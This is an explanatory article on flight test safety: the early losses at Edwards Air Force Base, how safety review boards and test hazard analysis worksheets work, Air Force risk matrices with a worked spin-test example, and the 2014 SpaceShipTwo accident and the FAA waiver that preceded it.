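# Hazard analysis, safety review boards and stop authority in flight testing

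## How safety review became formal after the losses of the 1950s

Edwards Air Force Base, in California's Mojave Desert, has been the main American site for testing new military aircraft since the late 1940s. Before a hazardous test there now, reviewers from outside the test team examine its safety plan, and a commander signs to accept the remaining risk. Histories of the early jet years record many deaths but describe almost none of this. The case that the deaths led to the reviews, and that the reviews then stopped the deaths, is weaker on both counts than it looks.

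### The death counts, official and popular

The official figures for deaths are poor. The Air Force Flight Test Center History Office's *Ad Inexplorata* (1996) gives at least 13 for 1948, when the base was still called Muroc, but describes the surviving records as "very incomplete". One of the dead was Captain Glen Edwards, whose YB-49, a jet-powered flying-wing bomber, crashed with four other men aboard. The base was named after him the following year. Howard Lilly, the first pilot lost by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, had died a month before Edwards. For the 1950s, *Ad Inexplorata* describes losses program by program and gives no yearly total.

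Smithsonian magazine's *Neil Armstrong’s X-15 flight over Pasadena* reports that 13 test pilots were killed at Edwards in 1948 and that 62 pilots died there in nine months of 1952, about seven a month. The 1948 figure roughly matches the historians' count, but they counted all deaths, not just those of test pilots. Five people died in the YB-49 alone, so the number of pilots killed that year was probably smaller, unless the missing records hide others.

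The figure of 62 deaths in nine months of 1952 cannot be right for test pilots. The Los Angeles Times' *Test Pilots*, a mid-1990s profile that credits the base for its facts, puts the toll at about 55 military and civilian test pilots since the late 1940s. The figure is also unlikely to cover all pilots who died at the base, whatever they were flying. The Air Force Flight Test Center History Office calls 1948 "particularly tragic" because of 13 deaths, and it is hard to believe that its historians passed over a year with nearly five times as many. The figure may originally have counted a wider group of Air Force pilots and later been repeated without saying so, but that is a guess.

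The other rate in circulation comes from the foreword to Macmillan's edition of *The Right Stuff*, Tom Wolfe's 1979 book on test pilots and the first astronauts. According to the foreword, almost one in four career Navy pilots died in accidents as late as 1970. That rate covers whole careers and Navy pilots of every kind, not test pilots specifically, so no count from Edwards can confirm or refute it. Wolfe also describes a run of ten deaths among the friends of one Navy couple, first at Jacksonville in Florida and then at Patuxent River in Maryland, the Navy's main test center. The ten deaths are not a total for Patuxent River, and several had nothing to do with testing. One man crashed in a swamp in a trainer, another went off the end of a carrier when the catapult lost pressure, and a third passed out at altitude because his oxygen system lacked a hose connection. Only one of the deaths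 Wolfe describes clearly happened during a test maneuver, a power dive in which the pilot was still reading out his instruments when he hit the ground.

### Who decided, and what a pilot could refuse

A handful of officers could make the main decisions in a very dangerous program. The Bell X-1 was a rocket plane built to find out whether a piloted aircraft could pass the speed of sound. Bell's pilots took it to Mach 0.8, eight-tenths of that speed, and the Air Force's Engineering Division then decided that a military pilot should do the rest. Albert Boyd, who ran Air Force flight testing, chose Chuck Yeager with the help of Fred Ascani. Recollections gathered in *Other Voices* cite Yeager's coolness and his "willingness to follow instructions" among the reasons. Yeager reached Mach 1.06 on his ninth powered flight, in October 1947. The program raised the speed in steps and Boyd chose the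 pilot carefully, but neither safeguard was a check by outsiders.

By 1951, a new military aircraft type went through eight phases of testing, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office. The manufacturer demonstrated that it was airworthy, Air Force pilots judged whether it met the contract and deserved production, and later phases supplied the data for the pilots' handbook. The process produced plenty of paperwork about the airplane, but no phase covered the hazards of an individual flight. Scott Crossfield, a NACA test pilot who arrived at Edwards in 1950, called it "an Indianapolis without rules".

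The Air Force could also put an aircraft into production despite a test pilot's written warning. In 1953 Lt. Col. Frank Everest flew the service's evaluation of the North American YF-100, a fighter that had passed Mach 1 on its first flight. He found serious stability and control problems at high speed, and his report recommended substantial changes and a second evaluation before production. The manufacturer persuaded the Air Force to let a group of operational pilots try the airplane. These pilots, who had no training in finding such faults, loved it. Tactical Air Command wanted the fighter, and acquisition officials ordered it into production. Four aircraft then broke up in the air within a short time, killing two pilots. By then, more than 70 had left the factory.

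The history office concludes that independent judgment by Air Force testers is valuable. The office is part of the test center, so one would expect it to favor that conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it. However, the people who died were flying production aircraft. The failure was in the decision to buy the aircraft, and a safety board for test flights would not have reviewed that decision.

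Evidence of a pilot's right to refuse is slight. The Douglas test pilot Bill Bridgeman wrote in his memoir that he worried about taking on the X-3, a research jet. In the passage Swopes (2016) reprints, the company phrases the assignment as a request ("we would like you to"). A civilian could apparently consider a program before accepting it, and Bridgeman did fly the X-3, in October 1952. This does not show whether he could refuse a particular test without consequences. The Navy pilots in Wolfe's book explained each death by something the dead man should have done, and an unwritten rule kept them from talking about fear. Among such pilots, refusing a flight would have looked like admitting that one was not good enough to survive it. But Wolfe was writing literary reportage decades later, so his book is better evidence of pilots' attitudes than of any procedure.

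Formal review might have mattered most for the Bell X-2, a rocket plane meant to explore Mach 3. Everest flew it to Mach 2.87 in July 1956 and reported that its controls were only marginally effective at high speed. From wind tunnel work, simulation and data from his flights, engineers predicted very severe stability problems as the airplane neared Mach 3. On September 27, Capt. Milburn Apt reached Mach 3.2 on his first flight in the X-2, which then tumbled out of control, and he died. The account in *Ad Inexplorata* mentions nobody whose job was to check that day's flight plan against the engineers' prediction.

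### The dated steps toward formal review

The reforms with firm dates were prompted by late or unfinished aircraft rather than by the deaths. In 1958 the Air Force replaced its eight test phases with three categories and brought its own testers in earlier, because new fighters were reaching squadrons unfinished and needed long and costly refits. In 1972 it merged development testing with early operational testing, after the F-111 strike aircraft had reached its users at least five years late, and the Department of Defense returned to a policy of "fly before buy". Both changes gave Air Force testers more say over an aircraft than Everest had had, but neither created a board to examine the safety of a test.

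The X-15, a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, added another kind of check, live monitoring from the ground. NASA and the Air Force built a 400-mile chain of radar and telemetry stations for it, and for the first time engineers could follow a whole mission on strip charts as it happened. The Air Force Flight Test Center History Office describes this network in some detail but does not describe any readiness review, the meeting at which a program confirms that aircraft, crew and range are fit to fly.

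In 1969 the Department of Defense issued MIL-STD-882, its standard for system safety. System safety means searching a design or plan for hazards before anything fails, attaching a control to each one, and rating the remaining risk. Edwards later followed this principle. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process* calls the method used there "a system safety approach" and describes a base office, staffed by experienced test pilots and engineers with training in system safety, that takes part in every review. A safety review board of independent reviewers examines the plan and sets a risk level, which determines how senior an officer must approve the test.

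The document clearly resembles the 1969 standard but carries no date. Edwards may have adopted its boards soon after the standard or long after it, and an informal version may have come first. Losses continued into the 1960s, including an XB-70 bomber prototype destroyed in a mid-air collision in 1966. A dated founding order for the boards at Edwards or NASA would establish whether they began while losses were still high or after most of the decline. Without one, it is only a reasonable guess that the losses of the 1950s motivated the creation of the boards.

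### What brought the losses down

Deaths almost certainly fell. If the base's figure of about 55 test pilots killed is right, the average from the late 1940s to the mid-1990s was a little over one a year, compared with at least 13 deaths of all kinds in 1948 alone. These figures don't include flight hours, so nobody can use them to calculate deaths per flight hour or find the year in which that rate dropped.

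The choice of denominator for the death rate matters because the work changed. At least 47 different aircraft made their first flights at Edwards in the 1950s, nearly five a year. By the 1980s the center was spending years on each of a few types. The B-1B bomber took more than 3,000 flight test hours, and the plan for the B-2 included more than 26,000 test points, the separate conditions at which a crew takes data. An aircraft's handling is least known on the first flight of an untried shape, so fewer new shapes should mean fewer deaths even if procedures had stayed the same. Longer programs should have the opposite effect because they add hours in the air.

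Better theory, almost by itself, removed one cause of fatal accidents, inertia coupling, which had broken up the F-100s and sent Apt's X-2 out of control. In an aircraft with most of its mass along the fuselage and little in the wings, a fast maneuver at high speed can throw the nose violently up and sideways. NACA pilot Joe Walker survived an episode in the X-3 in October 1954, and engineers used data from the onboard instruments to begin to define the problem. After further tests with an F-100A, they worked out the mechanism and recommended a fix for that fighter and for later designs. This benefited everyone who flew those aircraft, including service pilots, whose flights no test board would have reviewed.

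Telemetry and simulation also helped, but less than their growth suggests. In April 1962, Neil Armstrong's X-15 bounced back up out of the upper atmosphere on its way home, which his simulations had not predicted. Controllers saw the problem on telemetry and, according to Smithsonian magazine, told him to turn hard left, but the air was too thin for his control surfaces to work. They could do nothing more to help, and he coasted to a point 45 miles south of the dry lakes before he could turn back.

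By the 1970s, testers on the F-15 fighter could clear a pilot to the next test point within the same flight. Earlier crews had landed and waited, sometimes for days, while engineers worked through the data. B-2 pilots still encountered several pitch-ups that the simulator had not predicted.

Another approach is to take losses with a stated cause and ask what would have caught each problem. *This week in Edwards history* (2017), a note from the 412th Test Wing, which runs testing at the base, traces the explosion of the X-1A to a leather gasket that reacted with liquid oxygen. A second note from the wing records the death of Iven Kincheloe, the Air Force's chosen lead pilot for the X-15. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *NF-104A December 10, 1963* reports that investigators blamed Yeager's crash in a rocket-boosted NF-104A on his decisions and, as an underlying cause, on poor training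 and preparation by the program's managers. The right-hand column below is inference.

| Loss | Cause given | What would have addressed it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| D-558-1, May 1948; pilot killed | Engine compressor failed and cut the control cables | Engine and airframe design |
| F-100A, from late 1954; four aircraft, two pilots | Inertia coupling | Theory; acting on Everest's report |
| X-1A, August 1955; pilot unhurt | Gasket reacted with liquid oxygen | Knowledge of materials |
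| X-2, September 1956; pilot killed | Inertia coupling above Mach 3 | Review of the flight plan against the forecasts |
| F-104, July 1958; pilot killed | Engine failure on takeoff, then a failed ejection | Engine reliability; a better escape system |
| NF-104A, December 1963; pilot survived | Pilot's decisions after poor preparation | Review of training and preparation |

These six cases are too few to generalize from, and they are included only because their causes were recorded. But safety review is well suited to preventing accidents like those of the X-2 and the NF-104A. Kincheloe's death would probably fall outside a modern board's main work, because hazard worksheets in the Flight Test Safety Committee's process cover only dangers created by the test itself, not those of flying in general. Even in the X-2's case, a board might not have prevented the loss. The Edwards board only advises,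 and a commander under pressure to reach Mach 3 could have read its warning and accepted the risk, though he would have had to sign for it.

Better records could separate some of these causes. An improved ejection seat saves pilots but not aircraft, so counting aircraft lost per flight hour separately from deaths would isolate its effect. In 1978, for example, the first Have Blue, Lockheed's small stealth demonstrator, crashed, but its pilot, Bill Park, survived with serious injuries. Recording the cause of each loss could show the effect of a review board, which ought to reduce losses from hazards that someone had already forecast without particularly changing losses from unforeseen ones. If Edwards, Patuxent River and NASA set up their boards in different years, the drop should also come at a different time at each.

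## Test hazard analysis and the rating of risk

The test team fills in worksheets before the review, and these make up most of what a safety review board reads. Each worksheet is called a test hazard analysis (THA) and normally covers a single danger that the test creates. The team records how the danger could arise, what it could lead to and what people will do about it, then rates the remaining risk.

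The Air Force Test Center (2022), the parent organization of the test wing at Edwards, sets the rules in its Instruction 91-202. The November 2022 edition still seems to be in force. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) lists it among the current references for Edwards. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's May 2026 rules for ground test facilities, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), still cite a local supplement to the instruction. No replacement had been found by October 2026, though one could have been issued after May.

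### The fields of the worksheet

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, the Air Force's word for an unplanned event that hurts someone or damages something. For example, a spin that the normal controls do not stop is a hazard, and hitting the ground is the mishap. The rest of the worksheet depends on this distinction.

The team lists under "causes" anything that could cause the hazard, such as a design weakness, a hardware failure, bad software, weather or an operator's mistake. The hazard analysis for SpaceShipTwo, which broke up in 2014, left out pilot error. The team describes under "effect" what would happen if nobody controlled the hazard, in words that match the severity scale, such as "loss of aircraft".

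Controls, which the Air Force also calls minimizing procedures, make it less likely that a cause will lead to a hazard. Corrective actions are emergency procedures meant to keep a hazard that has already occurred from leading to a mishap. Limiting a pilot to one turn of a spin is a control, and opening a parachute to stop the spin is a corrective action. The Air Force Test Center wants each control tied to a particular cause or effect, which makes it easy for a reviewer to spot a cause that nobody has dealt with. The sheet also has room for comments, but the team may not put instructions there.

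Demsher, a test safety engineer at Edwards, wants each entry to make clear who acts, when and how often. Demsher rejects phrases like "if able" because they impose no reliable requirement, and prefers "shall" to "will", which a reader could take as a prediction. The Air Force Test Center accepts both words. Conditions go at the start of the sentence to speed up the preflight briefing. In one of the handbook's examples, the condition (taxi tests on brakes that are at least 99% worn) comes before the requirement that fire trucks follow the aircraft.

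### Which hazards get a worksheet

The Air Force calls the hazards that belong on a worksheet "test-unique". Bird strikes, collisions with aircraft outside the test and sunburn among ramp workers don't normally qualify. Flight manuals, regulations and ordinary training already cover these hazards, and the Air Force Test Center expects everyone to follow that guidance. Listing such hazards on the worksheet would also make the test-unique ones harder to find.

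The team puts an ordinary hazard back on the list if the test makes it worse. For example, high-speed runs at low altitude through an area full of birds would probably need a sheet for bird strikes. A new aircraft has no normal operations yet, so the team treats all the hazards of its initial testing as test-unique. A first flight therefore needs a much broader analysis than a test of a new radio in an old transport.

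Some precautions apply to the whole test rather than to one hazard. The team writes these as general minimizing procedures, which are short standalone orders covering matters such as weather limits, the order of test points, the measurements engineers must watch and whether a chase aircraft must fly alongside to observe and assist. Demsher advises moving a control into these procedures when it would otherwise appear on several worksheets. A worksheet is better for a hazard with several causes or a complicated emergency response.

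### The order of preference for controls

The Air Force Test Center ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard, starting with the one it prefers:

1. Design the test so that the hazard cannot occur. The team can redesign the aircraft or decide not to do the test.
2. Change the test method to reduce the probability, the severity or the exposure, for example by approaching the condition in small steps.
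3. Add a safety device, such as a spin recovery parachute or an extra power source.
4. Add a warning device, or instruments that people watch during the test.
5. Rely on procedures and training, when changing the design or the method is impractical.

Procedures and training come last because people make mistakes. Arnold Engineering Development Complex cites human error rates of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for safety-critical work. If one of the main controls is a human action, the complex's analysts may not rate the chance of a mishap lower than level C, roughly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They also may not use procedures and training as the only control.

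These rules apply to ground facilities, and the risk chapter of the flight test instruction has no such floor. Many of the last safeguards in a flight test are things a person does, such as a pilot ejecting or an engineer calling for a recovery. On the Air Force Test Center's matrix, a hazard that could destroy the aircraft is high risk at level C. Applying the floor to flight testing would therefore keep many tests at high risk, however good the procedures were.

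NASA's hazard reports, like the Air Force flight test worksheet, set out causes, effects and controls, but they typically also pair each control with a way to verify that it is in place and works. The Air Force worksheet has no separate field for verification, so a reviewer has to ask about it.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

The team rates severity with all the controls in place, based on the most reasonable credible consequence, which may be milder than the worst one imaginable. The Air Force Test Center relies mainly on the severity descriptions and uses the dollar values as a supplement.

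| Severity | Description | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability; loss of an aircraft, facility or expensive system | $2.5 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital; severe or permanent damage | $600,000 to under $2.5 million |
| Marginal (3) | Minor injury with lost workdays; minor damage | $60,000 to under $600,000 |
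| Negligible (4) | Superficial injury; less than minor damage | Under $60,000 |

The costs include repairs, replacements and cleanup, but not the cost of a wasted test. Demsher gives the example of a hazard that forces an aircraft to return early from a $5 million mission. That could be a serious setback for the program, but it is not automatically a catastrophic mishap.

| Probability | Description | Chance of a mishap |
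|---|---|---|
| A | A real likelihood, for example because the test exceeds design limits | More than 10% |
| B | Unlikely, but no surprise if it happens | 1% to 10% |
| C | Unlikely, and a surprise if it happens | 0.1% to 1% |
| D | Highly unlikely, for example because others have done the test without problems | One in a million to 0.1% |
| E | So unlikely that the team may assume it will not happen | Less than one in a million |

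These percentages are chances over the whole period for which a commander accepts the risk, not per flight or per test point. The team then looks up the combination in a matrix whose cells are numbered from 1, the worst, to 20.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 High | 3 High | 7 Medium | 13 Low |
| B | 2 High | 5 High | 9 Medium | 16 Low |
| C | 4 High | 6 Medium | 11 Low | 18 Negligible |
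| D | 8 Medium | 10 Low | 14 Negligible | 19 Negligible |
| E | 12 Low | 15 Negligible | 17 Negligible | 20 Negligible |

A hazard can have several credible outcomes, and the worst does not always produce the highest rating. Suppose a hard landing has a 5% chance of causing $1 million in damage and a 0.05% chance of destroying the aircraft. The damage falls in cell 5, which is high, and the loss of the aircraft falls in cell 8, which is medium. At Edwards the sheet is given the higher rating, so this hazard would be rated high because of the milder outcome.

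### A worked example: spin testing

In a spin, a stalled aircraft rotates as it falls, and in some spins the normal controls cannot stop the rotation, so test aircraft often carry a parachute at the tail. The open parachute slows the rotation and pulls the nose down, and the pilot then releases it. The worksheet below is for an invented program of 60 spins in a new single-seat military jet, and its limits are illustrative. The test conductor it mentions runs the test from the control room and clears the crew from one test point to the next.

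| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Aircraft does not respond to normal recovery controls during an intentional spin |
| Causes | (a) The spin is flatter or faster than predicted. (b) The pilot applies the recovery controls late or incorrectly. (c) Fuel burn moves the center of gravity too far aft. |
| Effect | Aircraft hits the ground; loss of aircraft and death of pilot |
| Controls | (a) The pilot shall start with one-turn spins. After each spin, engineers shall compare the data with predictions before the test conductor clears the next. (b) The pilot shall practice each recovery in the simulator during the week before the flight. (c) Before each spin, the test conductor shall confirm that the center of gravity is within limits. |
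| Corrective actions | If the rotation has not slowed after two turns with recovery controls applied, or if the aircraft descends through 25,000 feet above the ground, the pilot shall open the parachute. Once the spin stops, the pilot shall release it. If the aircraft is still out of control at 10,000 feet above the ground, the pilot shall eject. |
| Rating before controls | Catastrophic, level A: cell 1, high |
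| Rating after controls | Catastrophic, level C: cell 4, high |
| Comments | Ratings cover all 60 spins |

The ratings come from made-up but plausible numbers. If the pilot failed to recover from 1 spin in 100 without hazard controls or a parachute, the chance of losing the aircraft over 60 spins would be about 45%, which is level A. If the hazard controls cut failed recoveries to 1 in 1,000 and the parachute failed 1 time in 20, the program would lose an aircraft in 1 of every 20,000 spins. The chance of a loss over all 60 spins would then be about 0.3%, which is level C.

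The risk has fallen by a factor of about 150, but the rating is still high. The Air Force Test Center tells reviewers that a precaution can reduce the actual risk without changing the assessed level. A medium rating would require a total risk below 0.1%, so the parachute would have to fail less than once in 60 uses. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 180 deployments in a row without a failure, far more than a spin program is likely to make.

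Ejection doesn't change the severity either. It may well save the pilot, and Demsher counts it as a control against death when an aircraft goes out of control. But the loss of the jet is catastrophic by itself, so the sheet would show the same severity with a good ejection seat or a poor one. A commander who looked only at the cell number would miss the difference in the pilot's chance of survival.

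The parachute also creates hazards. It could open by accident near the ground or fail to release after a successful recovery. A careful team would write separate worksheets for these.

### From single worksheets to the whole test

A small risk adds up when a crew takes it many times. In the spin program, normal recovery fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the crew then needs the parachute. If the 60 test points are independent, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8%. Someone who thought about one spin at a time would hardly expect to need the parachute during the program.

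The calculation assumes that the spins are independent, which is doubtful here. If the aerodynamic predictions are wrong, they may be wrong for many of the spins at once. If a single hidden flaw decided the outcome of all 60 spins, the total risk would stay close to 1 in 1,000. The early spins are also deliberately easier, so the risk is probably concentrated in the last few.

The probability scale covers the whole period of risk acceptance, so a team that uses it properly has already added up the repetitions on each hazard sheet, but not the risks from different hazards. If ten unrelated hazards each have a 0.05% chance of destroying the aircraft, each sheet falls in cell 8 and is rated medium. Their combined risk is about 0.5%, which belongs in cell 4 and is rated high.

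At the Air Force Test Center, a test's overall risk rating may not be lower than the highest rating on any of its hazard worksheets. It may be higher, and the Center notes that the combined risk frequently is. The minimum prevents a team from lowering the overall rating by averaging one dangerous hazard with several mild ones. The Center gives no formula for deciding when the overall rating should be higher. Reviewers are supposed to weigh the controls, the complexity of the test and their own experience, so two competent boards could reasonably disagree about whether ten medium-risk worksheets make a high-risk test.

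A team can also rate parts of a program separately, as long as the safety plan identifies which test points belong to which risk level. Envelope expansion, in which the crew flies step by step into speeds, altitudes or loads not yet shown to be safe, might be high risk, for example, while other flights are medium or low. The program as a whole keeps the highest rating of any part.

### Criticisms of the matrix

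The most common complaint about risk matrices is that people make up the probabilities, and Air Force testers largely agree. The Air Force Test Center calls the assessment subjective, and Demsher writes that test programs can rarely calculate meaningful probabilities because the systems are new and unproven. They therefore start from the descriptions of the probability levels. A reviewer may not know whether a risk is 2% or 0.5% but may well know that a similar test nearly ended in an accident, which is one of the Center's examples for level B.

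This only partly solves the problem, because the Center also expects the descriptions to match the percentages. A reviewer who picks "a real likelihood" has claimed a chance above 10%, whether or not anyone could defend the number. One could check the ratings against later outcomes, since the Center requires its test wings to keep a searchable archive of approved safety plans. But distinguishing a true rate of 1% from one of 0.1% would take several hundred comparable programs.

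Another objection is that the cells are too coarse. Level D alone covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. This can put hazards in the wrong order, at least by expected cost. For example, a 2 in a million chance of destroying a $3 million uncrewed aircraft is rated medium, with an expected loss of $6, while a 0.9% chance of $500,000 in damage is rated low, with an expected loss of $4,500.

Some of this tilt toward severe outcomes is deliberate. Arnold Engineering Development Complex explains that its own matrix does not scale severity and probability in proportion, which reflects an aversion to the worst hazards. That aversion is a sensible reason to treat a death as worse than its dollar cost, but it does not justify the width of level D and hardly applies to an aircraft with nobody aboard. The better defense is that the matrix only has to sort tests into a few groups for approval.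 It is adequate for that, but it would be a poor guide for deciding which of two hazards should get additional safety money.

Ratings are also hard to compare between organizations. A contractor may call a hazard "improbable" without giving a number, or may rate it before applying any controls. Demsher warns boards not to assume that such a rating is equivalent to an Air Force one. For example, an assessment of structural fatigue over an aircraft's whole life may have little bearing on a test in the aircraft's first few hours of flight.

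The most serious criticism is that a team can only rate the hazards it has thought of. The sources it searches, such as old safety plans, experienced colleagues and the manufacturer's analyses, mostly contain dangers already recognized. Predictions can also lower a rating. The Air Force Test Center allows a team to treat a normally hazardous test point as ordinary if analysis clearly shows a comfortable margin. That is reasonable when earlier tests have confirmed the model, but much less reassuring when the flight is meant to test the model. Even good simulators can fail to predict a problem, as happened with the B-2's pitch-ups.

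The Center tells reviewers to consider the potential for safety-related "unknown unknowns" when they set the overall rating. It also recommends smaller steps between test points when predictions are missing or doubtful, and it warns everyone involved not to assume that a test is safe because a board has approved it. The smaller steps are probably the most useful of these measures, because they can expose an unlisted hazard while some margin remains. The instruction about unknown unknowns lets a board give a test a higher risk rating than any of its worksheets, but it includes no method for judging how much higher.

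Software may now affect which hazards teams think of. Aerospace Testing International reported in April 2026 that the Air Force Test Center was using an AI tool to write first drafts of documents, including hazard analyses, which engineers must review and edit. The report describes time savings only for other kinds of documents and gives no evidence about the quality of the hazard drafts. Such a tool could find an old hazard that a busy team had forgotten. It could also make the analysis worse if engineers spend more time correcting a plausible list and less time asking what is missing.

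## SpaceShipTwo, 2014: a hazard analysis that left out pilot error

Scaled Composites, a builder of experimental aircraft in Mojave, California, had already identified the hazard that destroyed its rocket plane SpaceShipTwo on October 31, 2014. Its engineers rated the hazard catastrophic and calculated that it was extremely unlikely. Their analysis left out the cause of the accident, a pilot moving a handle too early. The breakup killed the copilot, Michael Alsbury, and seriously injured the pilot, Peter Siebold. The fullest account is *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

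### The feather and its locks

Scaled was developing SpaceShipTwo to carry Virgin Galactic's tourists on short trips into space. On a full mission, a carrier aircraft would release the vehicle at about 50,000 feet, and a rocket motor would then send it almost straight up to about 360,000 feet. For the fall back into the atmosphere, the crew would pivot the "feather" (the rear third of the wing and two tailbooms) upward by 60 degrees to increase drag and keep the vehicle stable.

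Locks and actuators both held the feather down. The locks hooked onto steel pins, while the actuators used compressed air to raise or lower the feather. Scaled had made the actuators strong enough to retract the feather after reentry, but not to resist the air loads near the speed of sound. Between about Mach 0.8 and 1.0, the air pushed the tail up hard enough to force an unlocked feather open. Above Mach 1.0 the load reversed, and by Mach 1.4 the air helped hold the feather down.

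Scaled wanted the feather unlocked during the climb, long before the crew needed it, so that they would discover a jammed lock in time to abort. Reentry without the feather would expose the vehicle to much higher speeds, loads and heat, but a crew that found a jam before Mach 1.8 could shut down the motor and glide home. Scaled chose to unlock at Mach 1.4 because this left time to abort and was safely past the speeds at which opening the locks could destroy the vehicle. The control for the hazard of a jammed lock therefore required the copilot to handle the locks soon after passing through those speeds.

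The feather had already moved on its own once, by about 0.8 degrees for less than a second, on the second powered flight in September 2013. The crew was slowing back through the speed of sound with the feather unlocked, deliberately close to the limits for that condition. The NTSB calculated that the air loads briefly exceeded what the actuators could hold.

### From release to breakup

The accident happened on the fourth powered flight. Investigators could time events to a tenth of a second or better using cockpit video, telemetry and footage from other cameras.

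| Seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The carrier aircraft releases SpaceShipTwo at about 46,400 feet (10:07:19.1 a.m.) |
| 2.5 | The rocket motor starts |
| 7.8 | Alsbury calls out Mach 0.8, as planned |
| 8.3 | His left hand is on the feather lock handle |
| 9.3 | He says "unlocking" and moves the handle, at about Mach 0.82 |
| 10.4 | Both locks are open |
| 11.5 | The feather starts to move, though neither pilot has touched the handle that raises it |
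| 12.3 | Siebold says "pitch up", and Alsbury repeats it |
| 13.0 | The feather starts to tear away from the wing |
| 13.3 to 14.3 | The tailbooms separate |
| 14.5 | The nose and cockpit separate |

In simulator runs after the accident, the vehicle took 23 to 26 seconds to reach Mach 1.4, so Alsbury unlocked the feather about 14 to 17 seconds early. The breakup began less than four seconds after he said "unlocking", so a warning from the control room would almost certainly have come too late. Siebold later said he had not realized that the feather was unlocked.

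SpaceNews reported that investigators could not establish exactly why Alsbury acted when he did. The NTSB thought it unlikely that he had misread his display, and blamed his workload. He was doing three tasks from memory, under time pressure, with vibration and acceleration he had not felt since his last powered flight 18 months earlier.

The crew got a caution message if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, less than three seconds after Mach 1.4, but no message when it became safe to unlock. The simulator did not model the feather being forced open, so unlocking early would have had no visible effect there. Four days before the flight, Alsbury unlocked late in the simulator and received the caution, and the team discussed it afterward. That may have made him more anxious to unlock on time, though nobody can know.

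### The missing branch of the fault tree

Scaled began its hazard analysis by listing what each system did and what would happen if it failed. The engineers classified "uncommanded feather operation" during the rocket burn as catastrophic. They then drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

In the fault tree, dated June 2011, Scaled assumed that the crew would unlock the feather at the right time. On that assumption, the unlocked feather could open by itself only if both the left and right actuation systems failed. Scaled calculated that the probability of this met its target of one in a million and decided that the feather needed no further protection.

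A more complete calculation would have looked roughly like this:

P(feather opens) ≈ P(crew unlocks early) × P(air forces it open after early unlocking) + P(both actuation systems fail after correct unlocking)

Scaled had in effect assumed that crews would never unlock the feather early. Because the air loads near Mach 1 could overpower the actuators, the true risk was probably close to the rate at which crews would make that mistake. To meet the target, they would have had to make it less than about once in a million flights. Even the lowest of Arnold Engineering Development Complex's human error rates, 1 in 1,000, is about a thousand times higher than that.

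The simulator record could not justify the assumption either. Alsbury took part in 112 runs in the months before the flight, and nobody reported an early unlocking. But even if he had done the unlocking in every run without error, his error rate could still have been as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence.

Scaled's approach followed FAA guidance for small certificated airplanes, which lets analysts assume correct crew action for tasks "evaluated and found to be reasonable". The NTSB objected that Scaled had not properly evaluated the unlocking task, which was still changing. The planned unlocking speed had risen from Mach 1.2 to 1.3 to 1.4 over three flights. Scaled's fault trees included human error only as a wrong response to some other failure, with no branch for a pilot's mistake in a vehicle that was working properly.

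The FAA had described this kind of mistake in a 2007 advisory circular, *Hazard Analysis for the Launch or Reentry of a Reusable Suborbital Rocket*, which Scaled said its own process matched. The NTSB notes that the circular's examples of human error include "using flight controls at the wrong time".

Pilots, engineers and managers at Scaled also understood that unlocking the feather near the speed of sound could be catastrophic, but the pilots' handbook had no warning about it. Investigators found only two documents involving the accident pilots that mentioned the excessive tail loads, a 2010 email and a 2011 slide. Neither explicitly described the catastrophic risk of unlocking early. Managers held three flight readiness reviews in October 2014, partly to get "independent/outside sets of eyes" on unidentified risks, but participants said the feather system did not come up.

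The program manager told investigators that Scaled counted on the pilot "to do the right thing". Scaled was therefore relying entirely on training, which ranks last in the order of preference for hazard controls. SpaceNews reported that at the board's hearing, NTSB member Robert Sumwalt pointed out that a single-point failure would be unacceptable in a mechanical system and asked, "So why would a single point human failure be acceptable?"

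The NTSB wanted analysts to identify single crew actions that, if done wrongly, would be catastrophic and leave no time to recover. Unlocking the feather was clearly such an action. This request was narrower than guarding against every misuse of the many controls that would wreck an aircraft if used at the wrong moment, which arguably no team can do.

### The permit and the waiver nobody requested

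Scaled needed an experimental permit from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose Office of Commercial Space Transportation regulates private launches. Section 437.55(a) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a hazard analysis that covers six sources of hazards: system failures, software errors, environmental conditions, human errors, design inadequacies and procedural deficiencies (eCFR, *Experimental Permits*, 2007). The company must estimate the likelihood and consequences of each hazard, then reduce them to acceptable levels.

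The FAA issued the permit on May 23, 2012, and renewed it on May 22, 2013. After the renewal, an FAA safety engineer raised questions about the hazard analysis. A review team concluded that the analysis did not meet the requirements on software and human error, and recommended that managers tell Scaled either to request a waiver or to supply more information.

FAA managers instead issued a waiver on July 9, 2013. Scaled had never asked for it, according to NTSB investigators and Scientific American's *Deadly SpaceShipTwo Crash Caused by Co-Pilot Error* (2015). The FAA waived the requirements again when it renewed the permit in May 2014, and once more on October 14, 2014, 17 days before the accident.

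The FAA found in its public notice that the waiver was in the public interest and would not jeopardize public safety (FAA, 2013). Its reasons included Scaled's training program, gradual approach to testing, chase planes and remote operating area. The NTSB considered this reasoning circular. The FAA had excused Scaled from analyzing human error partly because of its pilot training, but without that analysis nobody had shown that the training was enough.

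The FAA also failed to check whether Scaled was doing what the waiver described:

- **Faster simulator runs.** The notice said that Scaled ran its simulator at 1.4 times normal speed to train quick responses. All the recorded full-team rehearsals for the accident flight ran at normal speed during the rocket burn.
- **Two chase planes.** Scaled used one on the day, an aerobatic airplane with a ceiling of 16,000 feet, about 30,000 feet below the release. The FAA counted the carrier aircraft as an additional chase plane only during reentry. Scaled's permit application had not mentioned chase planes at all.

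Some FAA inspectors did not know the waiver's details, and a Scaled engineer saw it as "a way to relieve responsibilities". Inspectors watched the accident flight from the control room, but they could not cancel a launch even if they found a violation; they could only tell the company.

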